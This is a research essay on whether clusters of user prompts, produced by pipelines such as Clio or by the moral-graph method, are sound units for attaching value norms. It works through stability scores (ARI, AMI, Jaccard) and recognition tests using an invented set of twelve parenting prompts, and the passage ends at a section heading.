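# Validating clusters of user prompts as units for value judgments

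## How prompts are grouped and why values are attached to the groups

A prompt is what a user writes to an AI model, together with any earlier conversation that counts as part of it. Some prompts raise moral questions, and developers have to decide how a model should answer them. One family of methods sorts prompts into groups and attaches a single value, rule or piece of guidance, called a norm, to each group. The norm governs the answer to every prompt in the group, so even a sensible norm will produce bad answers if the prompts are grouped badly.

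Prompts are grouped because users send far more of them than people can judge individually. People can judge a few hundred situations with care. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), for example, collected human judgments on 300 moral scenarios. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) put three questions to 500 Americans, at a median of 15 minutes per person, or roughly 125 hours in total. Anthropic's users were sending millions of messages a day when *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described the company's system for sorting them, and OpenAI announced its billionth active user in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). People therefore judge groups of prompts, and software assigns prompts to the groups.

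### The clustering pipeline

Clio is the best-documented example of such software. It produces a partition, which assigns each conversation in a set to exactly one group. An algorithm or a language model, rather than a person, finds these groups, which are called clusters. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio to learn how people use Anthropic's model Claude and to catch abuse, not to attach norms, but a developer who wanted norms for all of a model's traffic would need a very similar tool.

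The work starts with a random sample of either the model's outputs or whole conversations. Sampling outputs favors long conversations, while sampling whole conversations gives long and short ones equal weight.

Next, a small language model (Claude 3 Haiku) reads each conversation and answers one question about it in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other proper nouns. For many analyses the question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The choice of question is probably the most consequential one in the pipeline for anyone interested in morals, because whatever the summary omits cannot affect the grouping. Tamkin and colleagues note that a question about the topic and a question about the user's prompting style will place different conversations close together. Their worked examples include small losses of detail. In one, a user wanted a caption for a clip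 about video marketing, and the summary described the topic as digital marketing. That loss hardly matters for a caption, but losing a detail such as the user's age could matter a good deal.

An embedding model (all-mpnet-base-v2 in Clio) then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, in which texts the model treats as similar lie close together. A model trained on different data can place the same summaries differently.

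The grouping proper is the job of k-means, a standard algorithm. The analyst picks a number of clusters, *k*. The algorithm starts from *k* centers, usually placed at random, assigns every embedding to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats these two moves until nothing changes. No round can increase the total squared distance

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

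where $x_i$ is the embedding of summary $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the center of the cluster it currently belongs to. The procedure stops at a partition that neither move can improve. That partition need not be the best available, and different starting centers can lead to a different one. The seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, can therefore change which conversations end up together.

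The number of clusters, *k*, sets how fine the partition is. Tamkin and colleagues adjust it to the size of the dataset, up to many thousands, and they keep the exact values secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed as a separate cluster. They also remark in an appendix that usage forms "a continuous manifold of conversation types, rather than discrete, well-separated clusters". This matters because k-means returns *k* clusters whether or not the data contain any gaps. If there are few gaps, many boundaries run through dense regions, and two conversations on opposite sides of a boundary may be nearly identical.

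A larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) names and describes the clusters. For each cluster, it receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The choice of labeling model doesn't affect which conversations belong to a cluster, but it matters because people asked to supply a norm for a cluster of several hundred conversations will mostly read the name and description.

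Names also feed the last step, in which Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. The software embeds names and descriptions, gathers them into neighborhoods of about 40 clusters, and has Claude propose broader categories, remove duplicates, assign each cluster to a parent and rename the parents. The sizes of the levels follow a fixed ratio,

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

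for $L$ levels, so that 1,000 base clusters under 10 top categories in three levels give a middle level of about 100. The instructions to Claude add that category names which clearly describe harmful behavior are "slightly preferred". That is reasonable for a monitoring tool, and it means that the purpose of the analysis has shaped the categories before anyone looks at them.

Coarse levels group dissimilar prompts together. In the worked examples, one question is about things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and another is about saving graphics-card capacity while training a language model. They are in different base clusters but share the top category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", so a norm attached to that category would have to suit both.

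Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio can process 100,000 conversations for just $48.81. On synthetic conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right category, but this figure measures only topic accuracy.

Later systems keep the design but change the settings. *Urania* (2025), a version with formal privacy guarantees, includes a plain baseline that summarizes conversations, embeds the summaries and runs k-means, with *k* chosen to give about 150 conversations per cluster. A million conversations would then yield about 6,700 clusters, regardless of how many moral distinctions the conversations contain. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) groups prompts to compare models. It uses GPT-5 mini to label each prompt's topic and intent in 12 to 20 words, with instructions to ignore sentiment, style and difficulty, although sentiment is often the only sign that a user is in distress. *Taxi*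 (2026) extends the approach to the individual steps of AI agents. Its simplest version also runs k-means on embeddings. In the more elaborate version, an agent builds and refines the tree of clusters, defining some of them by text patterns or by descriptions in ordinary language.

Scenarios can also be grouped by human judgments rather than by similarity of text. Morlat and colleagues form their contexts this way, grouping scenarios that involve the same kind of action when people judged them alike. This method requires collecting the judgments before forming the groups, and judgments are the input in shortest supply.

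### The moral graph

Clustering groups prompts but does not attach norms to the groups. For that, Klingefjord and colleagues propose a moral graph, which records which values people consider wiser than others, and in what circumstances. Formally, it is a collection $G = (S, C, U, V, E)$.

*S* is the set of scenarios, situations in which it is unclear how a model should behave. The study used three: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and a user asking what weapons the January 6 rioters carried. *C* is the set of moral contexts, short phrases that name a morally significant aspect of a scenario, such as "When advising someone in distress". *U* is the set of participating users. *V* is the set of values, each written as a values card, and *E* is the set of edges between them.

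A values card comes from an interview in which GPT-4 asks a participant what the model should consider in a scenario. When the answers are slogans, GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to when making such a choice. It keeps the things the participant regards as part of living well and drops those that are merely useful. For instance, the card "Igniting Curiosity" lists signs of genuine curiosity in the user and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions.

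An edge means that one value is wiser than another in a given context. A value is wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other value in that context, because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other or balances it with further concerns. GPT-4 writes a short story about a fictional person who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. A majority of yes votes creates an edge. The study ended with 85 values and 100 edges. The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm originally used to rank web pages by their links, to find the winning value for each context. A value scores well if other high-scoring values point to it, so a vote for A over B also adds weight to D when someone else has judged D wiser than A.

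The full process takes scenarios and users and returns contexts, values and edges, or $(S, U) \to (C, V, E)$. Participants supply the values and votes, and a language model generates the contexts.

That division of labor matters because an edge applies only within its context. On the parenting question, participants agreed that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity was a gain in wisdom when the issue was a child's motivation. They found no such order between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. A model using the graph must therefore identify the context first. In a demonstration, one of the researchers played a parent whose child refuses his Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders, because he hates how it makes him feel. GPT-4 generated phrases describing the state of the conversation, matched them to the context phrases on the edges, retrieved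 the winning value and based its answer on the items on that value's card. None of the study's three scenarios was about medication, and Klingefjord and colleagues count the good answers as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. They draw the same conclusion from a survey test that used values from other scenarios.

An error in matching a prompt to a context affects every later step. For example, the phrases describing a frightened child might lie closest to a context about motivating children. The model would then retrieve a value that participants had good reason to rank first, but for a different situation. This mistake is hard to detect from the graph alone. About 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, but they were judging the order of the values, which a wrong match doesn't change.

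Moral contexts serve the same purpose as clusters in the other approach, since they stand for many prompts and determine which value applies. They are not strictly clusters, because they don't divide prompts into separate groups. One prompt can have several contexts, and these change as a conversation goes on. The researchers are also inconsistent about how broad a context is. They define it as an aspect of a scenario, but later say that in the experiments "the context is simply the prompt".

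The work grew out of a grant from OpenAI. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* described the goal as a single model that people across parties and cultures could all call wise. The 2024 paper left training for later. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned synthetic data, an open model and a further paper. The institute released the model in 2024 as *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. It tags passages of its answers with a type of situation, such as "forbidden thrills", and the consideration behind the passage. Its training data are synthetic conversations in which a chain of prompts to a language model identified the situation and the considerations, so the model is linked to the 500 participants only through its method. The model has no accompanying paper, and its documentation reports no check on whether the tags name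 the right situation. The institute has since turned largely to other subjects, including economic institutions after advanced AI. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents the moral graph as one example of a richer way to represent values, within a program that covers institutions as well as models.

### Twelve prompts about a child

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose a pipeline like Clio's has sorted twelve prompts into three clusters of four.

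| Cluster | No. | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 1 | My son is ten and ignores me when I tell him to turn his game off. How do I get him to listen? |
| | 2 | My daughter hits her little brother when she doesn't get her way. What should the consequence be? |
| | 3 | My 14-year-old came home two hours late. Is grounding her for a month too much? |
| | 4 | My dad locks me in my room whenever I talk back. How do I get him to stop? |
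| Medication | 5 | My son says his ADHD pills make him feel like someone else. How do I get him to take them? |
| | 6 | How many hours should I leave between doses of ibuprofen for a four-year-old? |
| | 7 | The doctor suggests antidepressants for my daughter, who is 15 and doesn't want them. Who decides? |
| | 8 | Can I crush my son's tablet into his yogurt without telling him? |
| Trouble at school | 9 | My son got suspended for fighting. Should I punish him at home too? |
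| | 10 | My daughter's classmates mock her in a group chat. Do I call their parents? |
| | 11 | The teacher says my son can't sit still and wants him tested for ADHD. Should I agree? |
| | 12 | My daughter is failing math and begs me not to send her back. What do I tell the school? |

Suppose also that a panel sees only the cluster names and gives the discipline cluster the norm "Help the parent set firm, fair limits and keep to them". The norm suits prompts 1 to 3 well enough, but a child wrote prompt 4 and may be in danger. Prompt 4 is about rules, talking back and punishment at home, like the other prompts in the cluster. An accurate summary of it ("advice about a parent who locks a child in their room for talking back") leaves out that the child wrote it, which is the one fact that should change the answer.

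Other prompts are close to the boundary between clusters. Prompt 9 could also fit under discipline and prompt 11 under medication, and a different seed or embedding model might move either of them. With four clusters instead of three, prompt 4 might get its own cluster, or the ibuprofen question might, since it is the only one that asks for a plain fact. K-means does not take into account which split protects the child.

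There are five main views about what would make a partition like this one sound. On the stability view, it is sound if repeating the analysis with another seed, sample or embedding model produces much the same clusters. On the recognition view, it is sound if people who read the prompts can see what each cluster has in common and tell which prompts belong to it. On the same-judgment view, all the members of a cluster must call for the same moral judgment, regardless of how similar their wording is. On the conventional view, people must choose the boundaries for a purpose and defend the choice, since there are no correct boundaries to discover. On the case-by-case view, groups should have no norms at all, and each prompt should be judged separately.

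## The view that a sound partition is one that comes back when the analysis is repeated

In the example of twelve prompts, the message from the parent whose son was suspended for fighting (prompt 9) could end up in the discipline cluster with one random seed and in the school cluster with another. The seed alone would then determine which norm the answer follows. The developer couldn't defend that to the parent, since the seed has nothing to do with the boy, the fight or the question. This is the best argument for the stability view.

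### The complaint about arbitrary treatment

Researchers who study automated decisions make the same argument about loans, medical treatment and the removal of online posts. They use the term "predictive multiplicity" when several models are equally accurate on average but give conflicting answers about the same case. In *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023) study training methods that add random noise to protect the people in the data. Retraining on the same data with fresh noise produces a model of similar accuracy that may reverse the decision on a particular case. They argue that such a decision loses its justification because it depends on the randomness rather than on relevant features of the case.

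They measure the problem case by case. If a share $p_x$ of the retrained models returns "yes" for case $x$, the disagreement about $x$ is

$$\mu(x) = 4\,p_x(1-p_x)$$

which is 0 when the models all agree and 1 when they split evenly. They also prove that the number of retrainings needed to estimate disagreement grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. If something similar holds for clustering, a moderate number of reruns would be enough to score a very large set of prompts.

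The share of affected cases can be large. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on resampled versions of COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. The models split about evenly on nearly a quarter of the people in the test set. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) reports that adjusting a classifier to treat groups of students more equally left 20% of the students with predictions comparable to a coin flip. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, studied language models that detect toxic text, which is the closest case to user prompts. The classification of about 30% of the texts could change with the training seed.

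These figures depend heavily on the task. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that many equally good models can still make mostly the same predictions, and the problem is then much milder than a worst-case analysis suggests.

Kulynych and colleagues argue that randomness in training doesn't make a model's decisions fair in the way that lotteries often are, because it comes at the wrong stage. Training happens once, and the resulting model then decides every case in a fixed way, so people with equal claims don't get equal chances. The outcome is no better than hiring in alphabetical order. Clustering works the same way. The software draws a seed once, and from then on every parent who writes something like prompt 9 gets the same randomly chosen norm.

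A developer could also pick one seed and keep it forever, which would make the decisions consistent but wouldn't supply a good reason for the rule behind them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, explains that a decision can be arbitrary either because the rules are applied inconsistently or because there is no good reason for them, as when a coach always picks runners by the color of their sneakers.

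It is less clear that a private company owes anyone a reasoned decision. A lender with a poor screening method mostly hurts its own profits, and the same chapter notes that companies are often free to decide arbitrarily. It argues that they still owe a justification when the stakes are high, out of respect for the people affected. Most prompts matter far less than a loan. But a developer who announces that a model follows values chosen by the public gives users something to rely on, and if the random seed determined which norm prompt 9 received, nobody chose that norm for it.

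*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), however, ties the concern to fields such as law and medicine, where decisions are important and have no equivalent alternatives. If the discipline norm and the school norm would both lead the model to suggest hearing the boy's side first, it makes no difference which of them the parent gets. So the argument supports requiring stable answers, or at least stable norms, but it supports requiring stable clusters only where a change of cluster changes the answer. Yet the standard scores measure only cluster membership.

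### Scoring the agreement between two partitions

The usual definition, as von Luxburg gives it in *Clustering stability* (2010), starts with two samples of $n$ items from the same source, $S_n$ and $S'_n$. The algorithm divides each into $k$ clusters, and instability is the expected distance $d$ between the results:

$$\text{Instab}(k,n) = \mathbb{E}\left[d\big(C_k(S_n),\, C_k(S'_n)\big)\right]$$

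A developer usually has only one dataset and must imitate the second sample. To do this, the developer perturbs the data many times, by drawing random subsamples or adding a little noise to the embeddings, and clusters each version again. The developer then compares the partitions in pairs on the items they share, averages the distances, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. How strongly to perturb the data is a matter of judgment, because too much perturbation destroys the structure the developer is looking for, while too little produces the same partition every time and makes any clustering look stable. The developer can also change the seed or embedding model instead of the sample, although most of the theory deals only with samples and starting centers.

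There are several ways to compare two partitions. The simplest is the minimal matching distance. Cluster numbers mean nothing in themselves, since cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 3 in the next, so one first finds the renumbering $\pi$ that makes the two partitions agree best and then counts the share of items that still disagree:

$$d_{\text{MM}}(C,C') = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[C(x_i) \neq \pi(C'(x_i))\right]$$

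The Rand index avoids renumbering by looking at pairs of items. Two partitions agree on a pair if both put the two items together or both keep them apart, and the index is the share of pairs on which they agree. It has a serious flaw when there are many clusters. Two unrelated partitions into 100 equal clusters agree on about 98% of pairs, simply because almost every pair is apart in both. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) removes this effect. It subtracts the value expected from random partitions with the same cluster sizes and rescales the result, so that chance scores about 0 and identical partitions score 1:

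$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}$$

Adjusted mutual information (AMI), which Vinh, Epps and Bailey introduced in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (2009), applies the same correction to a different quantity. The mutual information $I(U,V)$ is the amount by which knowing an item's cluster in partition $U$ reduces the uncertainty about its cluster in partition $V$. With $H$ for the uncertainty about a random item's cluster, a common version of the score is

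$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(U,V) - \mathbb{E}[I(U,V)]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(U)+H(V)\right) - \mathbb{E}[I(U,V)]}$$

Suppose a second run on the twelve prompts moves prompt 9 from trouble at school to discipline, and moves prompt 4, the message from the child whose father locks them in their room, from discipline to trouble at school. Two of the twelve prompts have moved, so the minimal matching distance is 2/12, or 0.17.

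The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the two partitions agree. Of the 66 pairs, each partition puts 18 together, six per cluster. The partitions share 12 of those, with all six in the medication cluster and three in each of the others. Each partition therefore joins six pairs that the other separates, which makes 12 disagreements and 54 agreements, so the Rand index is 54/66, or 0.818. Random partitions with these cluster sizes would average 0.603, so the ARI is (0.818 − 0.603)/(1 − 0.603), or 0.54. The AMI is 0.57.

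"82% of pairs agree" and "an ARI of 0.54" would thus describe the same event. All of these numbers would also be the same if prompts 1 and 10 had traded places. Yet moving prompt 4 means that a norm written for strict parents no longer applies to a frightened child, whereas moving prompt 1 only puts a routine question about video games in an odd cluster. The scores reflect how many prompts moved, but not how the moves affect the people who wrote them.

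### Scoring one cluster at a time

An average over the whole partition can hide the loss of a small cluster. *Understanding partition comparison indices* (2019) shows that the ARI mainly reflects agreement on large clusters and gives little or no information about small ones. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2016) recommends AMI when cluster sizes are uneven and some clusters are small, and the ARI when clusters are large and equal in size.

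Switching from ARI to AMI doesn't always help much. Suppose a first run sorts 1,000 prompts into four clusters, three with 330 prompts each and a fourth with ten prompts from children who describe danger at home. A second run produces only three clusters, with the ten prompts merged into one of the large ones and the rest unchanged. The ARI between the two runs is 0.99 and the AMI is 0.98. Either score would be read as near-perfect stability, even though the second run lost the cluster that most needed its own norm.

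Hennig (2007), in *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability*, proposed scoring each cluster separately because the same partition can contain both very stable and extremely unstable clusters. His method resamples the data and finds the new cluster most similar to each original one. Similarity is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of items in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them. A cluster's score is its average coefficient over many resamplings. In the example, the ten prompts now share a cluster with 330 others, so the coefficient for their original cluster is 10/340, or 0.03.

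| Score | Prompts 4 and 9 swap (12 prompts) | Ten-prompt cluster absorbed (1,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal matching distance | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Rand index | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| ARI | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| AMI | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Lowest Jaccard coefficient of any cluster | 0.60 | 0.03 |

*Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, in R Documentation, gives Hennig's guidelines for reading the average. A cluster that averages 0.5 or less has dissolved, and one below 0.6 should not be trusted. Between 0.6 and 0.75, a cluster may reflect a pattern in the data, but exactly which items belong to it is "highly doubtful". A valid, stable cluster should average at least 0.75, and a highly stable one at least 0.85. If the swap of prompts 4 and 9 were typical of many runs, the discipline cluster would score 0.6. The panel could then reasonably conclude that discipline questions are a real category,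 but still not know which prompts its norm would govern. Exact membership matters more here than in most uses of clustering, because the norm applies to every member.

The same documentation adds a warning that stable clusters may not be valid, especially when they come from an inflexible method.

### Stable partitions with the wrong number of clusters

The most inflexible method puts every prompt into a single cluster, which is perfectly stable but useless. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, showed that k-means has the same problem, at least in an idealized version that always finds the best solution for its data.

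Their main theorem is that instability goes to zero as samples grow if one partition of the underlying population achieves the smallest total squared distance and every partition that comes close to that minimum is similar to it. With enough data, the algorithm's result on any sample is nearly as good as the best partition, and therefore similar to it, so the results from two samples must also be similar to each other. The argument does not depend on the number of clusters. Under mild conditions, if the data have a symmetry that turns one best partition into a different one, the algorithm remains unstable however large the sample.

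Two of their examples show how little stability has to do with real groups. In the first, items are spread evenly along a line, with no gaps. For any *k*, the single best solution cuts the line into *k* equal segments, so idealized k-means is stable whether *k* is three, seven or seventy. Tamkin and colleagues remark that conversations form a continuum, which is uncomfortably close to this case. In the second example, the items fill two separate intervals of equal weight and *k* is three. One interval has to be split, and splitting either is equally good, so the result is unstable. If a little weight moves from one interval to the other, the tie breaks and the same wrong number of clusters becomes stable.

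von Luxburg has a picture that makes the point without any formulas. The data form three clumps, two of them near each other and the third farther away. Asked for two clusters, idealized k-means always merges the two neighbors. In terms of the prompts, the near clumps might be parents asking about punishment and children describing it, since both groups use the same words, and the far clump might be questions about medication. Every rerun would then put the children under the parents' norm, and the stability score would be perfect.

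In practice, k-means complicates this because it can stop at a local optimum instead of the best partition. Von Luxburg distinguishes "jittering", where boundaries shift slightly from sample to sample, from "jumping", where the algorithm lands on quite different partitions depending on where its centers start. She expects jumping to matter more. Jumping is also informative, because when there are more centers than clumps and every clump has at least one center at the start, the centers tend to stay in the clumps where they began, so the starting positions decide which clump gets split. A proof for two well-separated, bell-shaped clumps on a line shows that, under a suitable starting rule, k-means is stable with two clusters but not with three, where it splits each clump about half the time.

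Too many clusters therefore tend to give unstable results, while too few can give either stable or unstable ones. In one of von Luxburg's experiments, k-means was set to find two clusters in data with three clumps of equal weight, and it nearly always merged the same pair. When she gave one clump 60% of the data, the merged pair varied from run to run. This is a problem for attaching norms to clusters, because a stability check can miss that there are too few clusters, and that is the error that puts a child's message under a norm for parents.

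Current practice may have removed much of the useful jumping. Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, point out that analysts now choose starting centers carefully, run k-means many times and keep the best result. That brings real k-means close to the idealized version. With a reasonably large dataset, resampling then becomes trivially stable, so a developer with a million conversations could expect a high score for almost any *k* that was small compared with the data. Mourer and colleagues therefore perturb the data with noise instead, and they add a second requirement: a good partition should be stable, and no cluster in it should have a stable partition of its own. Their index is the difference

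$$\text{Stadion} = \text{Stab}_B - \text{Stab}_W$$

where $\text{Stab}_B$ is the stability of the whole partition and $\text{Stab}_W$ is the average stability of the partitions found inside its clusters. With three clumps and two clusters, the merged cluster splits cleanly in two every time, which raises $\text{Stab}_W$ and lowers the index. This is a real improvement, and it would separate the children from the parents if their messages formed distinct clumps in the embedding space. It can't help if they don't.

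Raw instability is also a poor guide to the number of clusters because it rises with *k* even when the data have no clusters. More clusters mean more boundaries and smaller regions, so a larger share of items lies close to an edge and can switch clusters. Picking the *k* with the lowest raw instability therefore favors partitions with few clusters. One remedy is to scramble each dimension of the data separately, which destroys any clusters, and to divide the instability of the real data by that of the scrambled data. Von Luxburg reports that in her experience such normalization often has no effect, though she hadn't studied it thoroughly. The chance correction in the ARI accounts for agreement between random labels, not for the stability that an algorithm shows on structureless data.

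She also limits the theory to datasets with about ten true clusters, not about a hundred. Clio can use many thousands. Nobody has shown what a stability score implies about the number of clusters at that scale.

### Instability as grounds for rejection

Defenders of stability can accept all of this and still make the more modest claim that instability can disqualify a partition, even though stability can't certify one. Von Luxburg takes this position when she writes that completely unstable solutions "should not be considered at all", while doubting that the most stable solution is always the best. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) support the distinction with a proof that instability has an upper limit, which depends on how much of the data lies in a narrow band around the cluster boundaries. High instability therefore implies a crowded boundary, with many similar items on opposite sides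 of it. The reverse doesn't hold, and they give counterexamples of stable partitions with a boundary that runs through a crowded region.

We can test the modest claim on the twelve prompts. Imagine 100 runs with different seeds. Prompt 9 is placed in discipline 45 times and in trouble at school 55 times. Prompt 11, about the boy whose teacher wants him tested for ADHD, is placed in medication 30 times and in trouble at school 70 times. Prompt 4 is placed in discipline every time. The disagreement formula gives 0.99 for prompt 9, 0.84 for prompt 11 and 0 for prompt 4. A developer would be right to hesitate before attaching norms to the first two. But prompt 4, which passes with a perfect score, is the one for which the norm is dangerous. Cooper and colleagues likewise note that a learning process can fully satisfy their measure of consistency and still be wrong every time.

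The claim also needs narrowing because an unstable analysis can produce a good partition. Suppose the prompts form four clumps at the corners of a square, with topic along one side (punishment or medication) and the writer along the other (parent or child). With two clusters, k-means will sometimes divide them by topic and sometimes by writer. The stability score will be very low, but the division by writer may be the one a panel needs. The random seed shouldn't determine which division is used, but a person can still choose one and explain why. That is enough to answer the complaint about arbitrary treatment.

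Instability also doesn't show that a case is morally difficult. Gomez and colleagues found that models often disagreed about texts on which the human annotators were unanimous. A prompt could likewise change clusters between runs even if everyone who read it would agree on the right answer. The problem would then be in the summaries or the embeddings, and asking a panel to deliberate longer wouldn't fix it.

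Repeating the analysis is still a useful way to screen individual prompts. Cooper and colleagues combine many models and decline to classify cases on which the models disagree too much, which improved accuracy on the remaining cases. A developer could similarly cluster the prompts many times, attach norms only to prompts that are consistently grouped with the same others, and send the rest to human reviewers or a cautious default. A prompt needn't be set aside if its two candidate norms would produce the same answer.

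How much this matters depends on how many prompts move, which has to be measured, and on whose prompts they are. In a dataset on contraception, Kulynych and colleagues found that decisions about people aged 16 to 30 depended more on the randomness of training than decisions about people aged 30 to 40 did. Gomez and colleagues found more arbitrary verdicts on texts that mentioned LGBTQ topics than on texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. If clusters of prompts behave the same way, some groups of users would get the default answer much more often than others.

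## The view that a sound partition is one people recognize

A cluster can appear in every run and still make no sense to the people who read it. The people who supply a norm have to debate it first, which they can't do without knowing what the cluster is about. If one panelist takes the discipline cluster to be about punishment and another takes it to be about family life, they may vote for the same norm with different prompts in mind. An auditor who later checks the model's answers also has to be able to tell whether the norm covers a given prompt.

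On the recognition view, people must be able to say what a cluster is about and tell which prompts belong to it. A cluster can meet the first requirement but not the second. For example, everyone might call the third cluster "trouble at school" but disagree on whether the question about ADHD testing (prompt 11) belongs there.

### Spotting the intruder

The best-known test of recognition was designed for topic models, which find recurring themes in a collection of documents. A topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each document is a mixture of topics. Researchers usually judged these models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents, and assumed that readers could make sense of the topics. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested that assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves*.

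They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. In the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people pick out apple at once. If the five real words have nothing in common, people have to guess. The topic's score is the share of the $S$ participants whose choice $i_s$ is the planted word $\omega$:

$$\text{MP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}\left[i_s = \omega\right]$$

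Guessing would give about 0.17. In a second task, participants saw a document's title and opening alongside four topics. The model had assigned three of the topics to the document, and participants picked the one that didn't belong.

The study tested three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, on about 8,400 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight online workers did each task. The model that generally predicted text best produced the topics that people found hardest to recognize. Chang and colleagues also suggest that topics become less useful to people as they become finer. A developer who chooses the number of clusters by a statistical score could likewise end up with clusters that score well but are hard for people to recognize.

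Some of the wrong answers were informative. One topic contained the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight participants chose "taxis" as the intruder. Their answer counted as wrong because the model had assigned "taxis" to the topic, but it correctly identified a word that didn't belong.

The test also works on clusters of whole texts. In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system that sorts texts by topic without embeddings. To evaluate it, they show a judge summaries of five texts from one cluster and one from another. They warn that scores depend on cluster size, since members of large clusters tend to be less alike.

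The result also depends on the choice of intruder. If readers see the four discipline prompts with the question about ibuprofen doses (prompt 6), they will pick the ibuprofen question, and the cluster will pass with the frightened child's message still in it. If the intruder is instead the question about the boy suspended for fighting (prompt 9), the choice is much harder, and some readers will probably pick the child's message because a parent wrote all the others. That would be the most useful result the test could give, but it requires showing readers the prompts themselves, since a summary may leave out who wrote them, and taking the intruder from a neighboring cluster. Cohen and colleagues take their intruders from a random cluster. In a partition with thousands of clusters, a random cluster is nearly always about something unrelated, so a high score is weak evidence that the boundaries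 are sound.

### Checking titles and members

A more direct check is to show reviewers a cluster's title and members and ask whether they match. Tamkin and colleagues did this for Clio, and their results fairly represent good practice in 2024. They reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters, across 100 clusters of ordinary conversations and 83 clusters of conversations that safety tools had flagged. The titles were accurate for 99% of the ordinary clusters and 96% of the flagged ones. Inaccurate titles in the flagged group were usually too generic about the type of harm. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle, such as a stock analysis request placed in a cluster about business case studies.

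These are good results for a tool that tracks how people use a model, but they are less reassuring if each cluster has a norm. At the same error rate, about 30,000 of every million conversations would fall under a norm written for something else. The 3% also covers only errors of topic, so a reviewer asked whether prompt 4 belongs in a cluster about discipline at home would say yes. The validation includes no figure for agreement between reviewers, so a second reviewer might have judged some conversations differently.

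The synthetic test covers the whole pipeline, but only at a coarse level. The researchers wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate 19,476 conversations within them in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It recovered the right category for 94% of conversations, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, with 18 categories of concerning topics such as dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop to evasive behavior by Claude, poorer synthetic data and overlap between categories. Accuracy was therefore lower on the conversations where a wrong norm would probably do more harm. A cluster that put parents and children together could still be scored as correct, because both would belong to the same broad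 category.

Clio is still in use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applied it to 249,834 conversations, using 17 questions about each, such as how critical the task was and how much agency the user kept.

Later work suggests that the result of a membership check depends heavily on how one asks. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), annotators saw social media posts next to the themes a model had assigned, and accepted about 90% of the themes for Bluesky posts. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) used a harder check on a different kind of text. A language model had to choose among the labels of all 64 clusters for each new text, and chose correctly 56% of the time, against 1.6% for guessing. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but a text can easily fit the title of its own cluster and fit another title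 just as well. Prompt 11, for example, fits both "medication" and "trouble at school". The harder check is the relevant one for norms, because the developer has to know which of two norms applies.

*Urania* measured how well a cluster's summary describes individual conversations in it. A language model scored the summaries from 1 to 5, and the average was below 1.4 for both the private system and the plain baseline modeled on Clio. This standard is strict, because a summary of 150 conversations can't describe each of them closely. The low scores still matter, because a panel that reads only the summary is in effect writing a norm for all 150 conversations.

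In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), two people labeled 100 advice-seeking prompts with one of seven topics. They agreed on 76% of the prompts, for a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With 25 topics, kappa was still 0.70. This is some evidence that people can recognize topics in requests for advice fairly well.

### Inferring a category and applying it

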